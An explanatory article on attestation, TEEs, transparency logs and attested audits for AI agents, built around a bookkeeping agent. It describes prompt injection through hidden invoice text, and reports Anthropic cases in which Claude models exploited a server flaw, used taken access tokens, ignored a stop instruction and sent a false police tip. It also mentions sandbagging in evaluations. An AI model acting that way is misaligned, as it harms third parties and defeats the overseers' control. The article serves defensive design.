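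WhatsApp's method left out the file names. It sorted the files by name, hashed the contents of each, and hashed the resulting sequence. Hess and colleagues give the example of a folder with one prompt for summarising long conversations and another for short ones. Its hash is

H(H(long prompt) ‖ H(short prompt)).

If someone renames the first file "ignored" and gives the second file the first one's old name, the contents stay in the same order when the files are sorted by name. The hash therefore doesn't change, but the service uses the short prompt for long conversations. An insider could do the same with weights by adding a spare file that reviewers overlook and later renaming it so that the service loads it as the model.

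The consultants recommended hashing the whole package, including names. Their detailed review of fixes lists the problem as unresolved, although the report's summary lists it as resolved. Meta replied that these files contain no executable code. It had stopped using a file format that can hide programs among the weights, which removes the worst consequence. However, swapping the prompt or model can still change what the service writes, even without executable code.

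Gloria Z warns of two more mistakes. The first is to hash a model's weights without recording how they are arranged, which a developer might do to hide the model's architecture. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 can fill a two-by-two table by rows or by columns. Multiplied by the input (1, 0), the first table gives (1, 3) and the second gives (1, 2), so two models with the same hash would give different answers. The second mistake is to hash the weights too early. If the software hashes 16-bit weights and then converts them to 8 bits, the hash does not cover the conversion. The developer should hash the converted weights, or measure the conversion program and its settings.

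### One public record for all users

Even if a hosting company publishes a hash, it could show the bookkeeping firm a different one and run a special version of the agent for that firm. A transparency log makes this hard to hide. The firm's software accepts a measurement only with proof that it is in the log, so the company would have to record the special version where others can see it. The log does not stop anyone from releasing malicious code, but it makes later discovery possible if someone checks the entries.

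Most such logs use a Merkle tree. The log operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is included, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree, or about 20 hashes for a million entries. A similar proof shows that a later version of the log contains every entry from an earlier one.

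A dishonest log operator can still mount two attacks, which *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) calls split view and rollback. In a split view, the operator shows different readers different histories. In a rollback, the operator shows a reader an old history that was once valid. Readers can detect both by comparing the roots they have received, or by requiring signatures from independent witnesses. Some systems run the log in a TEE, which makes it depend on the same kind of hardware as the agent.

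WhatsApp's log belongs to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare signs each entry and gives it a time and a serial number. At the time of the audit, entries were not linked to earlier ones, so Cloudflare could have shown two researchers different hashes under the same number, and they would have had to compare every entry to find out. Meta answered that an attack would require Meta and Cloudflare to cooperate. Meta still describes the log as a simple one without a Merkle tree, so users depend on Cloudflare's honesty.

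The user's software also has to consult the right log. WhatsApp's app originally accepted entries from any log that Cloudflare kept for Meta, including unmonitored test logs where an engineer could have registered a malicious image. The app now accepts only listed categories of entries.

### What Apple, WhatsApp and Tinfoil let outsiders check

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for its devices. Apple promised in *Private Cloud Compute* to log the measurements of all code on the servers and to publish the software image of every production build. Devices send data only to servers that attest to running a release listed in the log. Under the design, Apple also may not load more software on a running server to give its staff greater access.

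Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download the binaries of each release and start it in a virtual machine on a Mac with 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can modify the software in the virtual machine and run demonstration models. Apple has published source code only for selected components, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*, so researchers have to analyse machine code for the rest.

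In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists verifiable transparency among the requirements Apple kept. The new servers use Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Google Cloud says the two companies built an open-source host stack, the software beneath the virtual machines, to support that transparency.

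Meta divides what it logs into auditable and private items. Eligible researchers can obtain the binaries, the lists of withdrawn releases and the identities of approved host machines. Models and system prompts stay private, and outsiders see only their hashes. The log has 12 categories, including inputs that are easy to forget, such as the list of trending topics. Users can also export a report of their own requests with the attestation evidence, which researchers can compare with the log. Meta offers up to $300,000 for flaws such as a way to bypass code attestation.

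Tinfoil's design is the easiest to copy for a small agent. Gloria Z explains that the company keeps its settings in a configuration file and commits to that file in the kernel's start-up arguments, which the processor measures. The first program to run then enforces the file's requirements. Anyone with the image and the file can calculate the expected measurement and read the settings in plain text. However, a mistake in that first program could leave a setting unenforced.

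The bookkeeping firm will not inspect binaries itself, so a log helps it only if somebody else inspects them. Apple and Meta attract researchers who do this, but an agent with 50 customers may not. The agent's developer could pay a reviewer to rebuild each release and compare the result with the log.

### Frequent updates

Every release has a new measurement, even if the developer changed only one line. If the firm approves a single measurement by hand, its agent stops working at the next security update. The firm can instead have its software accept every logged release automatically, but it is then trusting the developer's release process and the people who watch the log.

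Meta releases a new base image every week. Log entries expire after a few weeks for these images and after some months for models, so that an insider cannot bring back an old version with known flaws. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn releases every three hours, and each signature on it is valid for 24 hours.

Weekly releases give reviewers little time, so Meta separates the base system from the application to let researchers examine only the part that changed. The drawback is that software inside the virtual machine, rather than the processor, now measures the application. Hess and colleagues warned that a malicious application could falsify its own measurement if it broke out of its container, the isolated compartment in which it runs.

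Security fixes cause a further delay. When a supplier shares a fix confidentially, Meta may hold back the affected binaries, typically for up to 90 days. An image that is valid for only a few weeks could therefore expire before any outside researcher sees it. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay and have an independent reviewer examine such releases in the meantime.

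### Proprietary code

A developer who wants to keep part of an agent secret can still log a hash of that part. The firm can use the hash to check that the secret part is the same as yesterday's or the one an auditor approved, but not to learn what it does.

Keeping model weights secret does the least harm. Gloria Z suggests treating them as numbers that open code multiplies and adds, in which case a reviewer can still understand most of the software without seeing them, though she doubts that real inference systems are so simple. A secret system prompt is a bigger problem for the bookkeeping firm, because it may contain the instructions the firm cares about. Secret runtime code is worse still, because it holds the bank password and can open network connections.

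The developer can reduce the problem by splitting the runtime in two. A small open-source program would hold the password, control the network and enforce the payment rules. The secret code would run in a separate compartment and could only send requests to that program. The firm would need to trust the open-source program and the barrier between the two, but it could learn from the published source code which payments the agent can make.

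## Checking the evidence, step by step

Once the developer has published the agent's expected measurement, the bookkeeping firm can check the running agent before handing over its bank password. Suppose the agent's runtime is in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD SEV-SNP server, and the verifier is a program on the firm's own computer. The firm's software has opened an encrypted connection but has not yet confirmed that the agent is at the other end. The field values below are invented but realistic, and long ones are shortened to their first four and last two characters.

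### The procedure

1. The firm's software sends a nonce, a random number that it will never use again. Here the nonce is 8c1f…a7. Without a nonce, the operator could record evidence from the approved agent, replace the agent, and send the firm the recording.
2. The software in the TEE asks the processor for evidence. The report has a 64-byte field for extra data. The software puts the nonce in one half and the hash of its public key for the connection, e41b…36, in the other. The processor adds the measurement, the firmware version and the debug setting, and signs everything. If the firm accepted the agent's own unsigned description instead, any program could claim to be the approved one.
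3. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate chain. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the key of this particular chip. Without this check, the operator could invent a report and sign it with a homemade key.
4. The verifier checks the revocation lists, in which an issuer names certificates it has withdrawn, for example because someone extracted the key from a chip. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the full title of RFC 9334, makes this check part of validating the chain. Without it, anyone holding an extracted key could sign reports for an unprotected machine. The verifier should also refuse the agent if it can't get a current list, because an attacker may be blocking the download.
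5. The verifier compares the firmware version with the lowest version that the firm accepts, here 27. Without this check, the operator could choose a machine with a known flaw. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. It let a malicious cloud host forge SEV-SNP reports, and AMD issued firmware updates to fix it.
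6. The verifier confirms that debug mode is off. In debug mode, the hypervisor can decrypt the virtual machine's memory. If the verifier ignored this setting, the approved agent could run with the right measurement while the operator read the password.
7. The verifier compares the measurement with the reference value from the developer's published release, 5d20…e9. Without this check, a genuine chip could vouch for a runtime that pays new suppliers without asking.
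8. The verifier compares the nonce in the evidence with the one the firm sent. Sending a nonce and failing to compare it leaves the firm open to the same recorded evidence as sending none.
9. The firm's software compares the key in the evidence with the key that the other end of the connection is using. Without this check, an impostor could pass on evidence from a genuine agent elsewhere. The comparison means something only if the measurement was right, because software fills this field and an altered runtime could put any key there.
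10. The verifier applies the firm's policy and issues a result. A verifier on another computer must sign the result, or the operator could send the firm a forged pass.
11. The firm's software acts on the result, and sends the password only after a pass. If the software logs a failure and carries on, as WhatsApp's virtual machine once did with altered model weights, the other ten steps achieve nothing.

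An agent that uses a protected GPU needs similar checks on the GPU's evidence. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* documents a service that runs AI models in TEEs. For this service, the verifier also confirms that the GPU started with debugging off and that its confidential mode is active.

A valid certificate chain shows that AMD made the chip, but not who owns the machine. The IETF architecture gives the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, even if other people's laptops are healthy. A verifier can do the same for servers by accepting only the keys of chips on a list. This restriction matters because someone who has a server at home can attack it physically.

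### Three attempts to pass the check

The firm's policy accepts two releases of the agent, so that an update does not lock the agent out. The firm runs the check three times, each with a new nonce.

| Invented field | Firm's policy | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Ends at AMD's root key | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Revocation | Not on a current list | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
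| Firmware version | 27 or higher | 27 | **22** | 27 |
| Debug mode | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Measurement | 5d20…e9 or 93b7…4c | 5d20…e9 | 5d20…e9 | 5d20…e9 |
| Nonce the firm sent | New each time | 8c1f…a7 | 19d4…0b | f26e…58 |
| Nonce in the evidence | Same as the one sent | 8c1f…a7 | 19d4…0b | f26e…58 |
| Key in the evidence | Any | e41b…36 | b903…44 | e41b…36 |
| Key on the connection | Same as in the evidence | e41b…36 | b903…44 | **70ac…1f** |
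| Result | | Pass | Fail | Fail |

In the first attempt everything matches, and the firm sends its password.

In the second, the hosting company has moved the agent to a server whose firmware it has not updated. This may be an oversight. The measurement is correct, but the firmware helps produce it, and firmware with a known flaw might sign a false one. The operator cannot make the old firmware report a higher version number. AMD's chips derive the signing key partly from the firmware version, so the signature would not match the certificate for version 27.

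In the third attempt, the evidence is genuine and new, but it describes a different machine from the one at the other end of the connection. A verifier that stopped after checking the nonce would accept it.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ran a similar test with a TPM emulated in software. His verifier accepted good evidence, detected a change to the value standing for the model, and rejected an old quote sent in answer to a new nonce. The signature was still valid after he changed the model value, so a verifier that checked only signatures would have missed the change. Because the TPM was emulated, the test demonstrates the logic of the checks but not the security of any hardware.

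### How recent the evidence is

A nonce limits when the processor could have signed the evidence. If the firm sent the nonce at 10:00:00.0 and received the evidence at 10:00:00.2, the processor signed it within those 0.2 seconds. The launch measurement in the evidence may be much older. If the virtual machine started three weeks ago, the measurement describes what it loaded then.

The IETF architecture describes two alternatives. The attester can include a signed time, and the verifier then accepts the evidence only if

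time of appraisal − time of signing < threshold.

This saves a message, but many TEEs have no clock of their own and would have to rely on an outside clock, which the operator could set wrong.

The other alternative is an epoch identifier, a value that a central service sends to everyone at regular intervals. Each attester includes the latest value in its evidence, so the verifier doesn't have to create and remember a nonce for every agent, which helps when there are thousands of them. But an attacker who delays the messages can make old evidence look current. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* include a 2026 draft that defines formats for such values. For one firm checking one agent, a nonce is simpler and safer.

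### Evidence relayed from another machine

The third attempt was a relay attack. Suppose the hosting company puts a fake agent at the address the firm contacts and keeps a genuine agent running on another server. The fake receives the nonce f26e…58 and passes it to the genuine agent, which returns valid evidence containing that nonce. The fake then forwards the evidence to the firm. Nothing is forged, and the evidence is only a fraction of a second old.

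The firm's software can detect the attack by checking the connection key. The evidence contains the hash of the genuine agent's public key, e41b…36, and changing that hash would invalidate the processor's signature. The fake cannot use the genuine agent's key on its own connection because the matching private key is in the genuine agent's protected memory. It has to use its own key, 70ac…1f, which doesn't match the hash in the evidence.

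With Cohere, the customer's software instead encrypts each request with the attested key, so any machine in between can forward the request but cannot read it. The Secret Network Foundation (2026) announced a product in which the evidence includes a fingerprint of the virtual machine's web certificate, which customers can compare with the certificate on their connection.

This protection fails if someone steals the private key. In the WhatsApp audit, Trail of Bits considered an attacker who had obtained the key for a single session. At the time, the evidence contained nothing unique to the session, so the attacker could have kept it and run a fake server anywhere, indefinitely. Meta responded by adding a random number from the user's connection to every report.

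Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that this fix prevents the reuse of old evidence but not a live relay, and list Meta's system among those still vulnerable. In slides from July, Sardar (2026) shows how an attacker can copy the user's number into a second connection to a genuine AI agent and get evidence that contains it. He adds that putting the public key in the evidence gives no protection if anyone besides the agent has the private key, for instance because another service supplied it.

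A stronger method ties the evidence to a secret that only the two ends of one connection share. Slides from a March meeting of the IETF (2026) give the formula

extra data = H(public key ‖ exported value),

where both ends calculate the exported value from the connection's secrets. Suppose the fake agent has stolen the genuine agent's private key. It now has one connection to the firm, with the invented exported value 91d0…6e, and another to the genuine agent, with 3be8…02. The genuine agent's measured software uses the value from its own connection, 3be8…02, so the evidence does not match what the firm calculates.

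How much this matters depends on how easily a key can leak. The vulnerability that Sardar and colleagues reported, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. PT Security's *PT-2026-28509* (2026) rates the attack as highly complex because the attacker must first extract the temporary private key. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the research breaks one way of tying evidence to a connection, not confidential computing as a whole. Anjuna sells a competing design, but its narrower reading fits the facts, since a hosting company that controls only the hypervisor cannot take the key without another flaw. Still, a firm choosing a new system has little reason to accept a design in which one leaked key lets someone impersonate the agent.

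### The IETF's work on attested connections

Secure web connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS). Two computers begin with a handshake, an exchange of messages in which they agree on keys and the server proves its name. The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* charters a working group to add attestation to TLS 1.3. The group may define extensions but may not change existing messages or the way TLS derives its keys. It plans to produce a document on use cases, then a standard.

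Its members disagree about when to send the evidence. In *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, Reddy, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) propose sending it during the handshake, so that the connection cannot open until the check is complete. In *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, Fossati, Sardar and colleagues (2025) propose sending it just after the handshake, over the established connection. The two sides overlap, since four of the five people who wrote the 2026 draft also worked on the 2025 one.

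Sardar and colleagues tested the handshake approach with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They modelled seven ways of tying evidence to the connection and found a relay attack on each. Some tied the evidence to an early shared secret, but none tied it to the key that encrypts the user's data. They argue that the evidence should come only after the handshake. Sardar has a stake in this as a co-author of the rival proposal, but several of the affected developers have confirmed the problem. Cocos AI and Edgeless Systems published security advisories, Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake, and an earlier IETF draft was withdrawn in July 2026.

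*Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) would allow both a check during the handshake and further checks during a long connection. Sardar and colleagues answer that the later checks already provide all the security, so the earlier one only adds complexity.

One argument for attesting during the handshake is that it saves a trip across the network. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) reports measurements that suggest this saving is small on a local network. Markus Rudy, who works on Edgeless Systems' Contrast software, measured the time from opening a connection to receiving evidence. The median was 140 milliseconds on AMD SEV-SNP and 1,020 on Intel TDX, and checking the TDX evidence took another 340. Opening a plain connection to a neighbouring machine took less than 2 milliseconds. The tests were preliminary,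 and saving a trip would matter more between continents.

The handshake proposal reached version 06 on 5 August 2026 but was still an individual draft, so the working group had not adopted it. Supporters of the other proposal asked for adoption in March. Deployers therefore have no finished standard to follow. Sardar reports that Google, Microsoft and SCONE already attest after the handshake. On present evidence that is the better choice, but the software must hold back all confidential data until the check has passed, even though the connection is already open.

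### Background check and passport at Cohere

Cohere uses both message patterns, depending on the processor. On AMD servers it uses the background-check model. A proxy program on the customer's system sends a nonce, receives the raw evidence, and appraises the processor's part itself. It sends the GPU's part to NVIDIA's service, which compares it with NVIDIA's reference values. The customer's system is both the relying party and, for the most part, the verifier.

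On Intel TDX servers, Cohere uses the passport model. The virtual machine sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, an online Intel service, in response to a nonce from that service. Intel returns a signed token valid for a few minutes. The customer's proxy checks Intel's signature, the approved measurements and the encryption key in the token.

This version doesn't use the customer's own nonce, so a token may describe the machine as it was a few minutes earlier. An attacker gains little by copying the token, because the private key stays in the virtual machine. Ritz and colleagues set a stricter rule: relying parties that want new evidence for every connection must reject a token unless the verifier has tied it to the current connection.

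A token also allows a kind of fraud that raw evidence does not. Intel's signature shows that the evidence met a policy, but someone has to check which one. The Secret Network Foundation's product, for example, lets operators add their own policies. A dishonest operator could write one that accepts any software and obtain a valid token. Cohere's tokens therefore contain the policy's name and hash. If the firm doesn't compare these with the policy it expects, it has checked only that Intel issued the token.

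*Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026) recommends the background check when evidence must be as recent as possible, and the passport when speed and scale matter or the relying party cannot reach the verifier. The bookkeeping firm should use a background check before it hands over its password, since it does this rarely and has a lot to lose. Its bank might deal with 10,000 agents on Intel, AMD and Arm hardware. A passport is more practical for the bank, which can then check one verifier's signature instead of handling every manufacturer's format. Agents with valid tokens can also continue if the verifier goes offline for a minute.

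The patterns also differ in privacy. Sending evidence to an outside verifier reveals which agent the relying party is dealing with and when. With a passport, the verifier can identify the agent but does not need to be told whom the agent contacts. Running the verifier on the firm's own computer avoids disclosure to an outside party, except for any GPU evidence sent to NVIDIA.

Wherever the verifier runs, the firm has to get the program and its policy from somewhere. Ritz and colleagues warn against a web page that downloads the checking code from the server being checked, because a dishonest server could send code that always reports a pass. Cohere's customers install the proxy on their own systems. Before accepting a new policy for AMD servers, the proxy checks a signature that links the release to a public transparency log.

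### A standard format for tokens

Intel, AMD and Arm each have their own format for evidence. RFC 9711 defines a common one, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), which is a signed set of named claims such as the nonce, the debug status and an expiry time. According to Sokolov, the RFC became a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's formal standards, in 2025. An agent's developer can use EAT now, but a verifier still has to read the manufacturers' own formats.

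The vocabulary for results is less settled. Two IETF drafts would let a verifier classify an attester as affirming, warning, contraindicated, or none (no conclusion). A common vocabulary would help a bank that receives results from several verifiers. In the second attempt above, a verifier might report a warning about the old firmware. The bank could then let the agent read an account balance but refuse its payments. Until the IETF finishes these drafts, the bank and each verifier have to agree on what each result means.

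### Releasing a key after the check

Key release enforces the result of attestation by giving a TEE a secret only after its evidence has passed. Without the password, the agent cannot make a payment, whereas it could carry on working if the firm only displayed a warning after the second attempt.

A confidential virtual machine usually starts without secrets, because whoever stores its image can see everything in it. It also loses what is in its protected memory when it stops. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* points out that operators constantly start and stop machines, so a replacement needs a way to recover long-lived secrets. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, can supply them, but it usually relies on a control system that the operator may run. Attestation replaces that reliance with a check of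 the new machine's evidence.

NVIDIA's design for protecting a model's encrypted weights releases the key in four steps:

1. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine that contains the serving software and can fetch the encrypted model.
2. A program inside the virtual machine, the attestation agent, contacts a key broker outside it and asks for the decryption key.
3. The attestation agent collects evidence, and an attestation service checks both the hardware and the software measurements.
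4. If the evidence passes, the key broker releases the key into protected memory, where the model can be decrypted without the operator seeing it.

NVIDIA notes that the design does not protect against flaws in the serving software. A program with the right measurement could still receive the key and leak the weights through a bug.

The bookkeeping firm can use the same method on a small scale. After the first attempt, its software encrypts the bank password with the public key e41b…36 and sends it. The virtual machine should create the public key and its matching private key itself. If the firm's key broker supplied the private key, the broker would hold a copy, and anyone who broke into the broker could impersonate the agent.

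The broker's policy needs as much protection as the secrets. An attacker who adds one measurement to the list of approved software can make the broker send every key to a program the attacker chooses, and all the signatures will still be valid. The firm could require two people to approve each policy change.

### Checking again before a payment

Evidence describes a machine at the time of signing, but a bookkeeping agent may keep the same connection open for days. Mihalcea proposes that the other party ask for new evidence before a high-impact action, such as a payment. On Rudy's TDX figures, a full check with a new connection takes about 1,020 + 340 = 1,360 milliseconds, which is acceptable before a large payment but too slow before every message.

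A repeat check is useful only for things the evidence can show, such as whether the manufacturer has revoked a certificate or the firmware is now below the required version. A launch measurement, however, stays the same while the virtual machine runs. The evidence will show that the agent has since loaded a new tool or a different payment limit only if measured software recorded the change, for example in one of the registers that TDX provides for this purpose. Even then, as Mihalcea points out, something could change between the check and the payment.

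The firm also cannot take back a password it has already sent if a repeat check fails. Ritz and colleagues note that a failed check limits further exposure but does not protect data already sent. The firm can reduce the damage by never releasing its main password. If the bank allows it, the firm can instead give the agent a credential that expires after 15 minutes and covers only payments to approved suppliers, and renew it only after the agent passes a new check.

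## What a verified code identity says about behaviour

If the bookkeeping agent passes every check, the firm knows which program received its password but not what that program will do with the next invoice. A language model chooses the agent's actions, and its choices depend on what it reads.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, divide an automated decision into a person's intention, a program, an input and an output. A TEE can supply evidence that

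output = program(input),

which means that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. The evidence does not show that the program does what the person intended, or that the input is true. If a program fetches a weather report from a certain website, a TEE can confirm where the report came from but not whether it is raining.

A reviewer can often read ordinary code and tell whether it will behave as intended. For example, a line that refuses payments above a set limit works the same way for every invoice. But a model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read them and reliably predict how the model will respond to an invoice it has never seen.

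### Hidden instructions in an invoice

Prompt injection means planting text in material that a model will read to change what the model does. A fraudster could send the firm a PDF invoice with a sentence in white letters on a white background, stating that the supplier has a new bank account and that the firm's owner has approved it. A person sees an ordinary invoice, but the model also receives the hidden sentence. If the model acts on it, the agent pays the fraudster. A web page that the agent opens to look up a supplier could also contain planted text.

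The agent's attestation evidence is valid both before and after a fraud caused by a sentence hidden in an invoice. The measurement covers the runtime, the weights and the system prompt, none of which has changed, but it does not cover inputs such as the invoice. Encrypted memory does not help either, because the hidden sentence arrives through the same channel as legitimate invoices.

A payment rule in the runtime's ordinary code still holds when hidden text misleads the model. The firm needs another kind of evidence for every decision that the rules leave to the model.

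### Unwanted actions without an attacker

A model can also act badly when nobody has tried to mislead it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions Claude models took on real websites. Most of the cases were what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

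Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. After getting an error from a university's public analysis tool, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used the flaw to run commands there and finish its calculation. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a settings file and used them to query public data that a local government offers only for a fee. Evaluators asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

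In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. It sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

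Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone swapped a model or altered a program. If Anthropic had run the models in TEEs, every hash would have matched. A measured prompt might have helped a little in Philadelphia, since a reviewer who read the instructions could have noticed the missing rule about forms. It would not have helped with the form that Haiku submitted too early, because the instruction to stop was already in place.

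A model's behaviour also depends on what it has been told about its surroundings. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers an earlier report on evaluations in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but was connected to the open internet because of a configuration mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. A hash of the prompt would have confirmed its wording, but not whether its description of the environment was true.

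### Running a safety test inside a TEE

The main attempt to close the gap between code identity and behaviour is to test the model inside a TEE and sign the result together with the model's hash. A customer can then check that the model they are using is the one that was tested.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed this for an auditor and a developer who do not trust each other. The auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the developer cannot train the model on them, and the developer wants to keep the weights secret. The process has three stages:

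1. If the model is too large for the TEE, a first TEE makes a smaller copy by storing the weights less precisely. It signs a statement that links the hashes of the original and the copy.
2. A fresh TEE creates an encryption key and attests to it. The developer and the auditor check the evidence, then send the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, releases a single overall result, and publishes it in a transparency log with the hashes of the model and the test.
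3. When a customer wants to use the model, another TEE loads it and stops if its hash differs from the logged one. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the test result.

Anyone who copies the design should make sure that the second-stage signature covers the result itself. The published pseudocode lists only the two hashes as signed data, although the text describes the result as bound to them.

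The team built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, stored at 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies). They compared the enclave with the same number of processor cores outside an enclave, and with a GPU running the model at 16 bits.

| Measure | Enclave | Same cores, no enclave | GPU, no TEE |
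|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers, MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to the reference summary, XSum | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies, ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and about 8 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of the GPU, but this matches the ratio for the unprotected processor (2.61 / 0.12). For the enclave, their prices give

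5.80 / 0.12 ≈ 48 times.

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the price because it required renting a larger machine. The rest of the gap comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. Most of the gap should disappear on protected GPUs.

Others have built similar tools. TikTok describes ManaTEE, which runs a widely used evaluation program on a confidential model in a TEE. *Cove*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, notes that earlier projects wrote a new protocol for each kind of audit, and provides attested steps that auditors can recombine. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has carried out a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Such designs are meant for an evaluator with secret tests and a developer with secret weights. However, the pilot does not yet give Anthropic's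 customers evidence about the model they use. They would need a published result containing the hash of the model that answers their requests.

### How much a test score tells the firm

An attested score removes doubt about who ran the test and on which model, but not the usual doubts about testing. The score depends partly on chance, because models generate text with some randomness. For example, the same 4-bit model gave toxic replies to 2.4% of the ToxicChat prompts in the enclave, and to 2.0% and 1.7% in two runs outside it. Schnabl and colleagues also mention research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and a TEE would sign those results too.

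The bigger problem is that an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Suppose an auditor tests the bookkeeping agent on 500 invoices with hidden instructions, and the agent resists all of them. By a standard rule of thumb, the firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate on invoices of this kind is below

3 / 500 = 0.6%.

If an agent's weights and code are public, as reviewers would like, a fraudster can test invoices on an exact copy until one works, then submit that one to the real agent.

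The tested system must also be the one in use. A bare model's score is weak evidence of how the same model will behave with a bank password and a payment tool, so the auditor should test the whole agent, including its system prompt and tools, in a simulated bank. The firm should also be careful with the first stage of Attestable Audits, which lets a developer test a smaller copy of the model and deploy the original, because the two behave differently, judging by their MMLU scores.

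### Signed statements about training and data

Developers often publish a model card, a short document about how they trained and tested a model, and readers have to trust that it is accurate. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) built a system that signs the statements on such cards. A program in an SGX enclave hashes the inputs, trains or tests the model, hashes the outputs, and puts the results in the attestation evidence. The team tried it on six small classifiers, the largest with 14.7 million parameters, using census records, photographs of faces and film reviews.

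Laminator can attest to accuracy, to how well a model withstands manipulated inputs, and to fairness. One of its fairness measures compares how often two groups receive a certain answer:

|P(answer = 0 | group 0) − P(answer = 0 | group 1)|.

If a model predicts a low income for 70% of women and 60% of men, the formula gives the difference between the two rates, 0.10. The signature confirms that the formula gave this result on a particular set of test data. People still have to decide whether the formula suits the purpose and whether 0.10 is acceptable.

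A developer could also write an enclave program that reports 99% accuracy for everything. Laminator's verifier therefore keeps a list of which measured programs may attest to which properties. Someone has to review those programs as well as the agent.

Laminator does not work for large language models, whose training data may not fit in protected memory. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) extends the method to Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100. Training software usually leaves the data on an ordinary disk, where the operator could alter a record after the TEE has hashed the file, so PAL\*M hashes each record as it is used. The software also usually reads the records in random order, which would change the result of an ordinary running hash. PAL\*M instead turns each record into a large number and multiplies the numbers within a finite field, which gives the same result in any order.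 Each number also depends on the record's position in the file, so the operator cannot swap two records unnoticed.

PAL\*M can attest to fine-tuning, quantization, test scores, single replies and whole chat sessions. The PAL\*M team used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini for most of these. The only model they trained from scratch was the much smaller GPT-2. They report less than 11% overhead for common operations, but overhead can be much higher when the data is on disk. Calculating statistics on a large collection of books from disk took 577 minutes with hashing and 332 without. When the data was in protected memory, PAL\*M added about four seconds.

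The firm can combine such statements. One might show that a developer fine-tuned model A on dataset D to get model B, and another that model B wrote a certain reply. Together they trace the reply back to D, but they do not show that D was accurate or free of deliberately planted harmful examples. For that, the firm needs a certificate from someone who has examined the data.

### Letting a model examine secret code

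If a developer keeps part of the runtime secret, a language model in a TEE could read that code on the firm's behalf and publish only a verdict. It would work as follows:

1. A TEE loads an examining model and a fixed question, such as "Can this program send the bank password to anyone except the bank?" Its evidence covers both.
2. The developer checks the evidence and sends the encrypted source code.
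3. The examining model reads the code and answers yes or no. A longer answer could reveal parts of the code.
4. The TEE compiles the same source code and hashes the result. Without this step, the developer could submit harmless code for examination and run something else.
5. The TEE signs the verdict with the hashes of the model, the question and the compiled program, then shuts down.

The firm learns that a known model gave a certain answer about the program that now holds its password. The answer may be wrong. The developer writes everything the examining model reads, and can add a comment claiming that an earlier audit cleared a suspicious function, or give that function a reassuring name. The developer can also keep trying. If the examining model wrongly approves 1% of malicious programs, and the attempts are independent, a developer who submits 100 versions has a

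1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of getting at least one approved. The TEE should therefore log every attempt, including the failures.

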